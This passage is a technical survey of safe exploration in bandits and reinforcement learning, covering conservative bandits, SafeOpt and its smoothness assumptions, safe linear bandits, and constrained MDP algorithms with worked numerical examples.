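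Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the constraint to the rewards actually received. This suits a borrower who must make repayments from actual rather than expected income. Their algorithm, GenCB, explores only if the constraint would still hold after a reward of zero. Suppose the default always gives a reward of exactly 0.5 and the first trial, in round ten, gives 1. The learner then has 5.5 against a required 4.5, so it can make two more trials even if both give nothing. If the first trial gives nothing, the learner must play the default nine more times before another trial. The guarantee is certain rather than probable, and the extra loss from this caution doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But the method requires nonnegative rewards and a default whose rewards lie in a known range.

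All of these methods need a value for the baseline's mean. If that mean is uncertain, comparing the alternative's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose an alternative is identical to the baseline and the learner knows only that their common mean is between 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 0.1, the comparison gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, which implies that the alternative may use up budget, when it must add at least 0.04. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) bounds the difference directly. In simulations where the learner began with 20 observations of varied actions, this reduced the share of rounds spent on the baseline from 88% to 19%. When all 20 observations came from the baseline, the share fell only from 94% to 92%. It fell to 12% only when the learner also used new data to revalue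 its past decisions.

Those simulations use a linear model, in which each action has a list of features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) had extended conservative exploration to this setting, where the features can also describe the user. The learner keeps a set of plausible weights, proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, and checks the budget under the least favourable. Trying one action also provides evidence about others with similar features. The upper bound on the number of baseline plays grows with the square of the number of features but not with the number of rounds.

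Playing the baseline usually provides little information about the alternatives. The problem is most obvious in a dueling bandit, where the learner shows a user two items and observes only which one the user prefers. If both items are the baseline, the user's choice is random and reveals nothing. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) avoids this by pairing the baseline with an unfamiliar item, which is always safe because the paper scores each pair by its better item. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a baseline that itself picks among all the arms at random, so every baseline play can reveal something new. It also allows the total expected loss relative to the baseline to grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas a fixed α = 0.1 would allow a loss of 50,000 over a million rounds of the running example.

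An operator who reviews results only periodically can relax the constraint instead. Garcelon and colleagues let the learner fall behind between checkpoints if playing the baseline until the next checkpoint would make up the shortfall. With a checkpoint every 100 rounds, the learner in the example can make its first ten trials immediately, because 90 baseline plays would then bring in the required 45. If checkpoints are far enough apart, the constraint no longer adds to the regret bound. But the learner must know when checkpoints are due, because if a check may come at any time, the learner has to meet the constraint in every round.

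### When actions change the state

In a bandit problem, a default play always adds αμ₀ to the budget. In an MDP, playing the baseline may not refill the budget at once, because earlier exploration may have left the learner in a state the baseline would never have reached. Suppose a shop tries a new ordering rule and fills its warehouse with goods that sell slowly. When it returns to the old rule, it still has to pay for storage. The old rule normally earns 0.5 a day and the constraint requires 0.45, but the overfull warehouse reduces earnings to 0.3 for 20 days. The budget therefore falls by another 3 while the shop follows its baseline, and regaining that amount takes 60 normal days.

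In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) compare the learner's expected reward, given the sequence of policies it has used, with what the baseline would have earned if followed from the start. They chose not to compare the rewards actually received, because even the optimal policy could fail that test through bad luck.

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, follows one policy throughout each stretch of many steps. It estimates the MDP from past data and finds the optimistic policy, the one with the highest average reward in any MDP consistent with the data. It then calculates the lowest average reward this policy could have. A policy that starts in an unfavourable state can take a while to reach its long-run average, so the algorithm also subtracts an allowance for this from every stretch, including those spent on the baseline. If the budget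 still can't be negative after the new stretch, the learner follows the optimistic policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

The total regret is still of order √T, as it is for the unconstrained version, but the bound on the number of baseline steps also grows like √T. The proof relies on the assumption that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, so no mistake can be permanent. In a simulated shop with room for six items, the baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step and the optimal policy 0.603. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint over 70,000 steps, whereas the unconstrained algorithm often did early on, especially when α was small.

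The problem is easier when learning is split into episodes that all start in the same state. An episode that follows the baseline then has the baseline's usual expected reward, whatever happened before, so it adds to the budget just as a default play does in a bandit. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

### A guarantee in every episode

A learner that can use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset later losses may still do very badly in a single episode. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected reward of every episode to be at least a threshold γ, set somewhat below the baseline's value, so good episodes can't make up for bad ones.

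Their algorithm, StepMix, explores in only part of an episode when it can't yet afford more. Each episode has H steps.

1. From the data so far, compute the optimistic policy.
2. Form H + 1 candidate policies. Each follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, with h running from 0 to H.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the value of each candidate.
4. Find the smallest h whose bound is at least γ. If this is h = 0, follow the optimistic policy throughout.
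5. Otherwise, mix this candidate with the one that switches a step earlier, in proportions that bring the lower bound down to exactly γ.
6. If no candidate reaches γ, follow the baseline.

Suppose γ = 2.2, and the lower bound is 2.4 for switching to the optimistic policy after two steps and 1.9 for switching after one. These candidates differ only at the second step. StepMix follows the baseline at the first step, the optimistic policy with probability 0.4 and the baseline with probability 0.6 at the second, and the optimistic policy from the third step on. The lower bound for this mixture is 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.2. As data accumulate, the bounds rise and the switch moves towards the start of the episode.

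With high probability, StepMix keeps every episode's expected reward at or above γ. Its regret over M episodes is of the same order as that of UCB-VI, which has no constraint, plus a term that depends on M only through logarithms. This extra term depends on κ, the difference between the baseline's value and γ, and roughly quadruples when a small κ is halved. In ten runs on random MDPs with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix never violated the constraint and converged to the optimal policy, while an unconstrained algorithm fell below the threshold in early episodes. Li and colleagues also prove that the baseline can come from logged data, if there is enough of it.

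### The limits of protecting an average

A constraint on the running total allows long runs of bad results after a good record. After 9,000 default plays in the bandit example, the budget is 450, which would cover 1,000 consecutive rounds without any reward. The UCB rule would normally drop such a bad arm much sooner, but the constraint would not require it to. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) prevents such runs by requiring every action to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same rule. In the example, this rule excludes all three arms with a mean of 0.4. It also makes exploration impossible when the arms are unrelated, because the learner cannot show that an untried arm meets the requirement without playing it. In a linear model, the learner can still work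 outwards from the baseline to similar actions.

Even this stricter rule limits only an average over possible outcomes, so it can still allow a single disastrous action. Suppose the reward is 1 if a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The standard drug cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures 60% but kills 1%. The new drug adds to the budget every time a doctor prescribes it, because a death counts the same as any other failure to recover. Giving a death a reward of −1,000 would not solve the problem. If an untried drug might kill every patient, the learner would need about 20,000 default plays before the first trial, but the constraint would then allow that trial even if it killed the patient. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk, but a threshold on expected reward can't ensure this either. Such harms need to be measured separately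 from reward and given their own limit.

The guarantee is also only as good as the baseline. If a hospital's standard treatment is poor, keeping 90% of its benefit protects patients very little. The baseline can also get worse. If the default's mean in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.4, a company that needs 0.45 per round to pay its bills will run short even if it never explores. Cheng did not test the new method on rewards that drift over time. Wu and colleagues cover alternatives whose rewards change arbitrarily, but the extra regret from meeting the guarantee then depends on the square of 1/(αμ₀), which is 400 in the example instead of 20, and the default's reward must still be fixed and known.

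## Finding the safe actions while staying among them

A drug's maximum safe dose applies to every trial separately, so the learner cannot use good results from earlier trials to offset a risky one, as a conservative bandit does. Often nobody knows in advance which actions stay within the limit. A doctor may know that a treatment must not raise the heart rate above 120 but not know which doses would, and must find out without giving an unsafe dose.

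The simplest version of this problem has single-step trials that don't affect one another. Even here, the learner needs two kinds of prior knowledge. First, it must know at least one safe action, or its first trial may be unsafe. Second, it needs a way to draw conclusions about actions it hasn't tried. It can do this with doses of a single drug, because 11 milligrams probably has much the same effect as 10. If the actions are unrelated, like 20 different drugs, it can learn whether one is safe only by giving it to somebody.

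Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They call a setting x safe if an unknown function f(x), such as a patient's comfort, is at least h. They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it has a maximum slope L:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between two settings. If the learner knows that f(x) is at least v, then every setting within a distance of (v − h)/L of x must also be safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about systems with unknown dynamics: without some assumption about their structure, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

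### SafeOpt

The algorithm, SafeOpt, is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting in few trials by keeping a statistical model of the unknown function. Engineers often use Bayesian optimisation to tune machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did so on real hardware.

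SafeOpt models the function as a Gaussian process, which treats its values at all settings as jointly normal random variables. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings. If ℓ is two steps of a dial and the standard deviation is 1 before any trials, one noiseless trial lowers the standard deviation to 0.47 one step away and 0.80 two steps away, but only to 0.99 four steps away.

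The model gives each setting a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and hence a confidence interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) with lower end l(x) and upper end u(x). The learner starts with a set S of settings known to be safe, and in each round it does the following.

1. Enlarge S by adding every setting x′ for which l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already in S.
2. Find the possible maximisers, which are the settings in S whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in S.
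3. Find the expanders, which are the settings x in S with u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside S. A good enough result at an expander would certify a new setting.
4. Try the possible maximiser or expander with the widest interval, and update the model.

Optimism and pessimism thus divide the work much as they do in Conservative UCB.

Suppose a muscle stimulator has settings from 0 to 12, the patient's comfort score must be at least 5, and the score changes by at most 1 per step. The therapist knows that setting 3 is safe. After a few trials there, the model's interval for its score is 6.5 to 7.5. The lower end guarantees a score of at least 5.5 one step away but only 4.5 two steps away, so the certified set is 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the intervals are 5.1 to 6.3 for setting 2 and 5.8 to 8.2 for setting 4. Only settings 3 and 4 could be the best, since setting 2's upper bound is below setting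 3's lower bound of 6.5. All three are expanders. Setting 4 has the widest interval, so the learner tries it. Once repeated trials narrow that interval to 7.2 to 7.8, its lower end also certifies settings 5 and 6.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the learner eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it can reach. The bound on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε². A simpler rule, which tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound, is just as safe but can stop exploring too early. In the example, it may settle near a good setting and never return to a mediocre one at the edge of the certified set, even if better settings lie beyond that edge. In simulations on 100 random functions, SafeOpt found better settings on average than this rule.

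The other two tests used recorded data, so they put no animal or patient at risk. In one, the algorithms recommended films that a user had already rated, and had to avoid any with a below-average rating. In the other, they chose electrode patterns for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats, using measurements from 351 earlier stimulations. SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe choice in either test, while GP-UCB, which applies the UCB rule to a Gaussian process, soon did.

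Trying the setting with the widest interval is a rough rule, because the most uncertain setting doesn't always reveal the most about its untried neighbours. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, instead pick the safe trial expected to give the most information about whether some other setting is safe. Their method also doesn't need a separate value for L, though it still relies on the Gaussian process being a suitable model.

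### Safe regions out of reach

SafeOpt can only move outwards from where it starts. Suppose comfort in the example falls to 4.9 at setting 7 and 4.8 at setting 8, then rises steadily to 8.7 at setting 12. The best setting is 12, but the learner can't certify it as safe without first crossing two unsafe ones. It therefore settles on setting 4, whose true score is 7.5, and more data won't change this.

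Some safe settings next to the certified set are also out of reach. If setting 6 scored 5.8 and setting 7 scored 5.3, the learner could guarantee only 4.8 at setting 7 and would never try it. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best reachable setting, not the best setting overall.

More starting points help if they lie in different safe regions. Another remedy is to interrupt a bad trial before it does harm. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot try uncertified settings and switches to a backup controller if a trial goes wrong, so the robot can find safe regions that are not connected to the first. The backup must work from whatever state the robot is in at that moment, and some systems have states from which no controller can recover.

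### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to apply the algorithm to a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two numbers, or gains, in the controller of a small commercial drone with four rotors. One gain set how strongly the drone reacted to an error in position, and the other how strongly it reacted to its own speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and a score computed over five seconds penalised errors and abrupt commands. They started from gains that kept the drone stable but made it fly poorly. The safety threshold had to be below the score of these gains, since otherwise the algorithm could not have certified any nearby gains as safe.

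The search covered 10,000 combinations, including some that would have made the drone crash. In the reported run, SafeOpt made 30 flights, and none performed below the threshold. The first few used gains close to the starting ones. The algorithm then tried more widely spread gains to enlarge the certified set, and finally concentrated on the best region, where the drone flew quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

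The result shows that the method can work on hardware, but it doesn't test the theorem. The researchers set β to 2 and left out the Lipschitz constant, so they certified a combination if its own lower bound was above the threshold. One run of 30 flights also can't show that failures are rare. If each run had a 5% chance of a crash, a single run would still avoid one 95% of the time.

In the drone's case, a low score served as a sign of danger. But a controller that reacts strongly may score well by following its target closely on average and still overshoot into an obstacle. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extended SafeOpt to several limits separate from reward, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. Each limit has its own confidence bounds, and the learner may try a setting only if it can certify that the setting meets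 every limit.

### A constant that nobody knows

SafeOpt's guarantee requires two numbers that describe how smooth the function is, one of which is the maximum slope, L. If the therapist in the example assumes that L is 1 but it is really 2, the learner certifies setting 6 as safe even though the trials at setting 4 guarantee a score of only 3.2 there. If the therapist cautiously assumes 3, even knowing that the score at setting 3 is exactly 7 guarantees only 4 at the neighbouring settings, so the learner never leaves its starting point.

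The other number is B, a bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions associated with the kernel. Roughly, the norm is larger for functions that vary more or bend more sharply than the kernel suggests. B determines how wide the confidence intervals must be. The original formula for the width also has very large constants. For 20 trials and δ = 0.01, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations on either side of the mean, even if the other quantities in the formula are small, so almost no action could be certified as safe.

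In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually setting β to 2, 3 or 4. They tested whether this matters by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and running each method 10,000 times on each function. A newer formula, in which β is the norm plus a term for noise, gives intervals narrow enough to use. In the table, performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum.

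| Method | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Runs unable to start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

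The average violation rate for β = 2 is modest, but an engineer has only one function to optimise and can't know whether it resembles the worst one. With the correct norm there were no violations, but the learner often couldn't explore at all. The correct norm is also unavailable in practice. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound from realistic knowledge of a machine.

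Their own algorithm, LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety test. It assumes a known slope L and a known limit E on measurement error. After a trial at x gives a reading y, it certifies every x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

In the example, a reading of 7.4 at setting 4 with an error of at most 0.3 means that the true score is at least 7.1, which certifies settings 2 to 6 as safe. If both assumptions hold, this guarantee is certain rather than probable. The Gaussian process now only guides the search, so a poor model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. The drawback is that LoSBO, unlike SafeOpt, has no proof that it eventually finds the best reachable setting.

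LoSBO did well partly because the researchers calculated each function's slope from the function itself and added 10% to get L. A user can't do this. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulator. That is easier than guessing an RKHS norm, but the safety of the real machine then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Estimating L from trials on the machine is circular, because those trials must already be safe.

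Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that L is about as hard to know as the norm, and they estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the trials so far and uses a value near the top of the range of their norms as the estimate. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum controller in 30 trials without a violation. But the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, which the researchers acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about the function.

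Such a belief is most doubtful near the edge of the safe region, where many systems change abruptly. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a controller that multiplies an error by a constant at each step. With a constant of 0.9999, the error slowly shrinks toward zero, but with 1.0001 it grows without limit. Data from the safe side may look smooth right up to the edge.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) allows for such jumps. The user describes a distribution of possible functions, which may include sudden drops, and the algorithm draws many that fit the data. The bounds at each setting are the lowest and highest values among these functions. This method also tuned a real pendulum safely, in 20 trials. It needs neither L nor B, but its guarantee depends on how well the user's distribution describes the real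 function. The debate has made the assumption easier to understand and state, but no method has removed it.

SafeOpt is also hard to use with many parameters because it checks a finite list of settings. With 100 values per gain, two gains make 10,000 combinations and six make a trillion. A coarser list is shorter, but neighbouring settings are further apart and so harder to certify. Fiedler and colleagues avoid the list by searching directly within the certified region around each past trial.

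### Safe linear bandits

The linear model used for conservative bandits is a stronger assumption than smoothness, and here it applies to cost as well as reward. Trying a few actions can then provide information about all the others, however far away. If the learner can choose any action in a convex region, the safe actions also form a single connected piece, so none are cut off from the others.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires every action to keep its expected cost within the limit. The learner first tries random actions from a small region known to be safe. It then considers only actions that meet the limit under every plausible set of weights, and picks the one with the highest reward under the most favourable of those weights.

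How well this works depends on how close the best action is to the limit. If the best action is within the limit by a margin the learner knows, regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The first phase must be long enough to certify that the best action is safe, and its length grows with the inverse square of the margin. If the best action is exactly at the limit, the guarantee weakens to T^(2/3), the same rate as for a bandit learner that explores for a set number of rounds and then commits to one action. This case is common, since the most effective dose is often the largest one allowed. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), by the same researchers, extends this work to rewards and limits drawn from Gaussian processes.

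*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2021) limits the policy's expected cost in each round and allows the policy to choose between actions at random. It assumes that the learner has one safe action with a known cost c₀ below the limit τ. Suppose τ is 0.5 and c₀ is 0.2. The best action costs exactly 0.5, but the learner's upper bound on that cost is still 0.6. The learner can play the best action with probability 0.75 and the safe action otherwise, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. It then gives up a quarter of the extra reward that the best action offers over the safe one. If c₀ were 0.4, the learner could play the best action only half the time and would give up half the extra reward.

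In general, if the upper bound exceeds the limit by w, the share given up is w/(w + τ − c₀). As data accumulate, w shrinks, and adding up the losses leads to a regret of order

d√T / (τ − c₀),

where d is the number of features, again up to logarithmic factors. Halving the safe action's margin therefore doubles the bound. The algorithm, OPLB, also enlarges the optimistic bonus on reward when the margin is small, so that the learner doesn't abandon a good action merely because it can't yet play that action often.

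Mixing actions in this way works even for unrelated arms. If no arm costs more than 1, the learner in the first example can play a completely unknown arm with probability 0.375 and keep the policy's expected cost at or below 0.5. Mixing removes the need for smoothness by weakening the limit, which now applies to the average cost and not to each action. If the unknown arm does cost 1, more than a third of patients receive a treatment at twice the permitted level. The rule therefore suits costs that matter only on average, such as the use of a shared resource.

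### Accepting some violations

Doubly optimistic methods are optimistic about an untried action's cost as well as its reward. In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) have the learner consider every arm whose lower confidence bound on cost is within the limit, then play the one with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. The learner treats an arm as safe until it has enough data to conclude otherwise, so it doesn't need a safe starting point or any similarity between arms.

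The argument that limits the number of bad pulls under the UCB rule also limits violations here. If an arm's cost exceeds the limit by g, its lower bound rises above the limit after at most about 8 ln T/g² pulls, as long as the confidence intervals hold. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 820 pulls for an arm that exceeds the limit by 0.3, and about 7,400 for one that exceeds it by 0.1. The number grows only logarithmically with T, so violations become rare if the run is long enough. The same researchers proved that, in a linear version, a combined measure of lost reward and violations grows like √T, and this rate is not divided by a safe action's margin.

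This approach is easiest to justify when a violation is mild and the operator can recover from it. If a score of 4.8 on the muscle stimulator means slight discomfort, a few trials at settings 7 and 8 are worthwhile to find setting 12, which a cautious learner would never reach. Fiedler and colleagues similarly argue that if a robot crash only spoils an experiment, allowing a few crashes can lead to a better controller. Avoiding all risk also has a downside, since every later patient receives a worse treatment than necessary.

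However, the bound limits the number of violations, not the harm from each one. It allows hundreds of pulls of an unsafe arm, which no clinic could accept. The method also takes its greatest risks at the start, when it has the least data, and a low rate of violations over 10,000 flights is no help if the drone breaks on the first. When a single violation can do this much harm, the cautious methods are the better choice, provided that someone can supply a safe starting point and a credible smoothness assumption.

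## Safety limits over whole sequences of actions

Some harms build up over many actions, so a limit on each action doesn't prevent them. A patient may tolerate any single dose of a drug but not ten in a row. An action can also look safe but cause harm later, as when a car speeds up before a sharp bend.

The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. If V_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode and V_c(π) is its expected total cost, the learner must

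maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ.

The learner knows the limit τ but has to discover the rewards, the costs and the effects of its actions. With one state and one step, this is the safe bandit problem of the previous section.

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes through a hospital, and its cost is the number of seconds it spends too close to people. The fast route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 15, and the slow route has a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 5. If the limit on expected cost is 10, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 10. A robot that always takes the same route must take the slow one to stay within the limit, so its reward is only 6. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) note in *DOPE* that the best policy in a CMDP may therefore have to be random, and that the standard method of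 working backwards from the last step fails because whether the robot can take a high-cost action and stay within the limit depends on its expected costs elsewhere. If everything about the problem is known, linear programming can solve it. The variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step, and both expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these.

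A limit on average cost treats a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode the same as one that incurs 1,000 in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, therefore propose also measuring the longest run of consecutive costly steps, which separates prolonged danger from brief lapses.

### Two ways to count violations

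Suppose the limit is 10 and the learner uses policies with expected costs of 12 and 8 in two successive episodes. One measure of violation adds up the differences from the limit, 2 and −2, and gives zero. The other ignores negative differences and gives 2. Over K episodes with policies π₁, π₂, …, the two measures are

- with cancellation: the sum of V_c(π_k) − τ;
- without cancellation: the sum of max(0, V_c(π_k) − τ).

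If the learner alternates between these two policies for 1,000 episodes, the first measure is still zero and the second is 1,000. Cancellation makes sense for a resource such as fuel, where savings today can cover extra use tomorrow, but not for crashes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a vehicle can't make up for hitting a wall by driving very carefully in the next episode. Yet most earlier guarantees for Lagrangian methods, the most widely used approach to CMDPs, allowed cancellation.

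### Putting a price on cost

A Lagrangian method sets a price λ on each unit of cost and maximises

V_r(π) − λ·(V_c(π) − τ).

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this by using reward minus λ times cost as its reward. After each policy update, the method changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(V_c(π) − τ)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it.

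In the hospital, the robot prefers the fast route as long as 10 − 15λ is greater than 6 − 5λ, which is when λ is below 0.4. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.02, every episode on the fast route raises λ by 0.1, so the robot exceeds the limit in the first four episodes. After that it alternates between the routes, because one fast episode raises λ above 0.4 and one slow episode brings it back. Over 1,000 episodes, the average cost is almost exactly 10, and the violation is only 20 with cancellation but about 2,500 without it.

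A neural network changes its policy gradually instead of jumping between routes, but the multiplier λ still reacts too late. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that λ is in effect a running total of past violations. It keeps rising until the policy is back at the limit, and by then it is so high that the policy becomes overcautious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one remedy, PID control, which makes λ also depend on the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty proportional to the square of the current violation, which takes effect immediately.

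Müller and colleagues reduce the oscillation by adding one term that favours random policies and another that favours a small penalty for exceeding the limit. The policy then settles close to one solution. They proved that both regret and violation, measured without cancellation, grow more slowly than the number of episodes, which nobody had shown before for a computationally efficient algorithm of this type. Their regret bound grows like K^0.93, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved this to √K. At 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 5,200 to 100. But the learner can still exceed the limit while the penalty adjusts.

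### Staying within the limit while learning

To avoid violations altogether, the learner must show that a policy is safe before trying it. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) does this for tabular problems, which are small enough for the learner to keep separate records for every state, action and step. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a known safe policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is below τ. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following.

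1. For each action in each state at each step, estimate the reward, the cost and the probabilities of the next states. Compute a confidence radius β = √(Z/n), where n is the number of past visits (or 1 if there have been none) and Z is a logarithmic term.
2. Add a bonus, a multiple of β, to the estimated reward.
3. Add a penalty of (1 + HS)·β to the estimated cost, where H is the number of steps and S the number of states.
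4. Calculate the cost of π₀ with these penalties. If it is (τ + c₀)/2 or more, follow π₀ for this episode.
5. Otherwise, consider all policies whose cost, with penalties, is at most τ. Use linear programming to find the one with the highest reward, including bonuses, and follow it.

The penalty has to be large because an error about where an action leads can affect the cost of the rest of the episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the penalty is large enough that no policy's true cost exceeds its calculated cost, so every policy the learner follows is safe.

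The learner can try unfamiliar actions only because the limit applies to an expected total, as in a bandit where the learner mixes actions. "Zero violation" here therefore still allows a disastrous action if it is rare enough. In a problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the penalty for an untried action is about 540, although a single step can add at most 1 to the actual total. If the safe policy leaves 0.5 of the limit unused after penalties, the learner can take the untried action in at most about one episode in 1,100. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate, but it is still about 5 after 10,000 visits.

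As with the bandit algorithm OPLB, the regret bound is inversely proportional to the safe policy's margin, τ − c₀. With A actions, the regret of OptPess-LP over K episodes is at most of order

H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c₀),

up to logarithmic factors, once K is large.

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it followed the safe policy for very long periods. Their own algorithm, DOPE, also uses a reward bonus and a cost penalty but, like CUCRL2, plans with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. It remains safe because the cost penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the favourable probabilities and the true ones. DOPE's regret bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

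DOPE follows the safe policy for an initial number of episodes of order

S²AH⁴ / (τ − c₀)².

If we ignore constants and logarithms, this is 125,000 episodes in the ten-state problem when the margin is 4, and two million when the margin is 1. A barely safe policy is therefore of little use as a starting point.

In one simulation, a device streaming media chose between a fast and a slow connection at each of ten steps. It had to keep its buffer from running empty while using the fast connection for no more than half the steps on average. The starting policy used only a fifth of that allowance. In 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the limit, while an algorithm that was optimistic about cost exceeded it significantly. By the end, DOPE's regret was growing more slowly than at the start, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. A less cautious starting policy reduced DOPE's regret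 only slightly.

Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for when a safe policy is known to exist but the policy itself is unknown. Its total violation stays below a constant no matter how many episodes it runs. But episodes below the cost limit can offset episodes above it in this total, so the guarantee doesn't rule out alternating between costs of 12 and 8.

### How much the learner must know at the start

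*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to limits on the average cost of every single step, so a low-cost step can't offset a high-cost one. An action counts as safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. The paper's algorithm, SVAE, uses optimistic cost estimates, like the doubly optimistic bandit methods. It therefore doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, though one must exist from the starting state, but it can violate the limits while learning. The total violation, counted without cancellation, is at most of order H√(SAK) for large K, up to logarithmic factors.

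The same paper shows that safety limits can make it easier to learn about rewards. If the limits rule out the actions with the most unpredictable results, the returns of the remaining policies vary less, and the learner needs fewer episodes to compare them. But the learner must first find out which actions to rule out, and this is slow if they exceed the limits only slightly.

A learner may also have several objectives, such as a car that should be both fast and economical. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for policies where improving one objective would worsen another. Finding the best compromises without limits and then discarding the unsafe ones doesn't work, because an unsafe policy may beat a good safe one on every objective and so keep it off the list. Their algorithms instead search only among safe policies, using high estimates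 of reward and high estimates of cost. The guarantee depends on prior knowledge:

- If the learner knows a safe policy with some margin, it never exceeds the limits, with high probability. It doesn't have to know the policy's exact costs, because it can estimate them cautiously.
- If it knows no such policy, it must first find one, and its total violation is at most a constant.

For the first case, Li, Shu and colleagues suggest starting a self-driving car with a cautious rule-based controller.

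In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, people's judgments of the system's outputs replace a numerical reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. Their method makes small random changes to the policy and asks people to compare the results, so the changed policies must be safe too. It adds to the objective a multiple of

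log(harmlessness − threshold).

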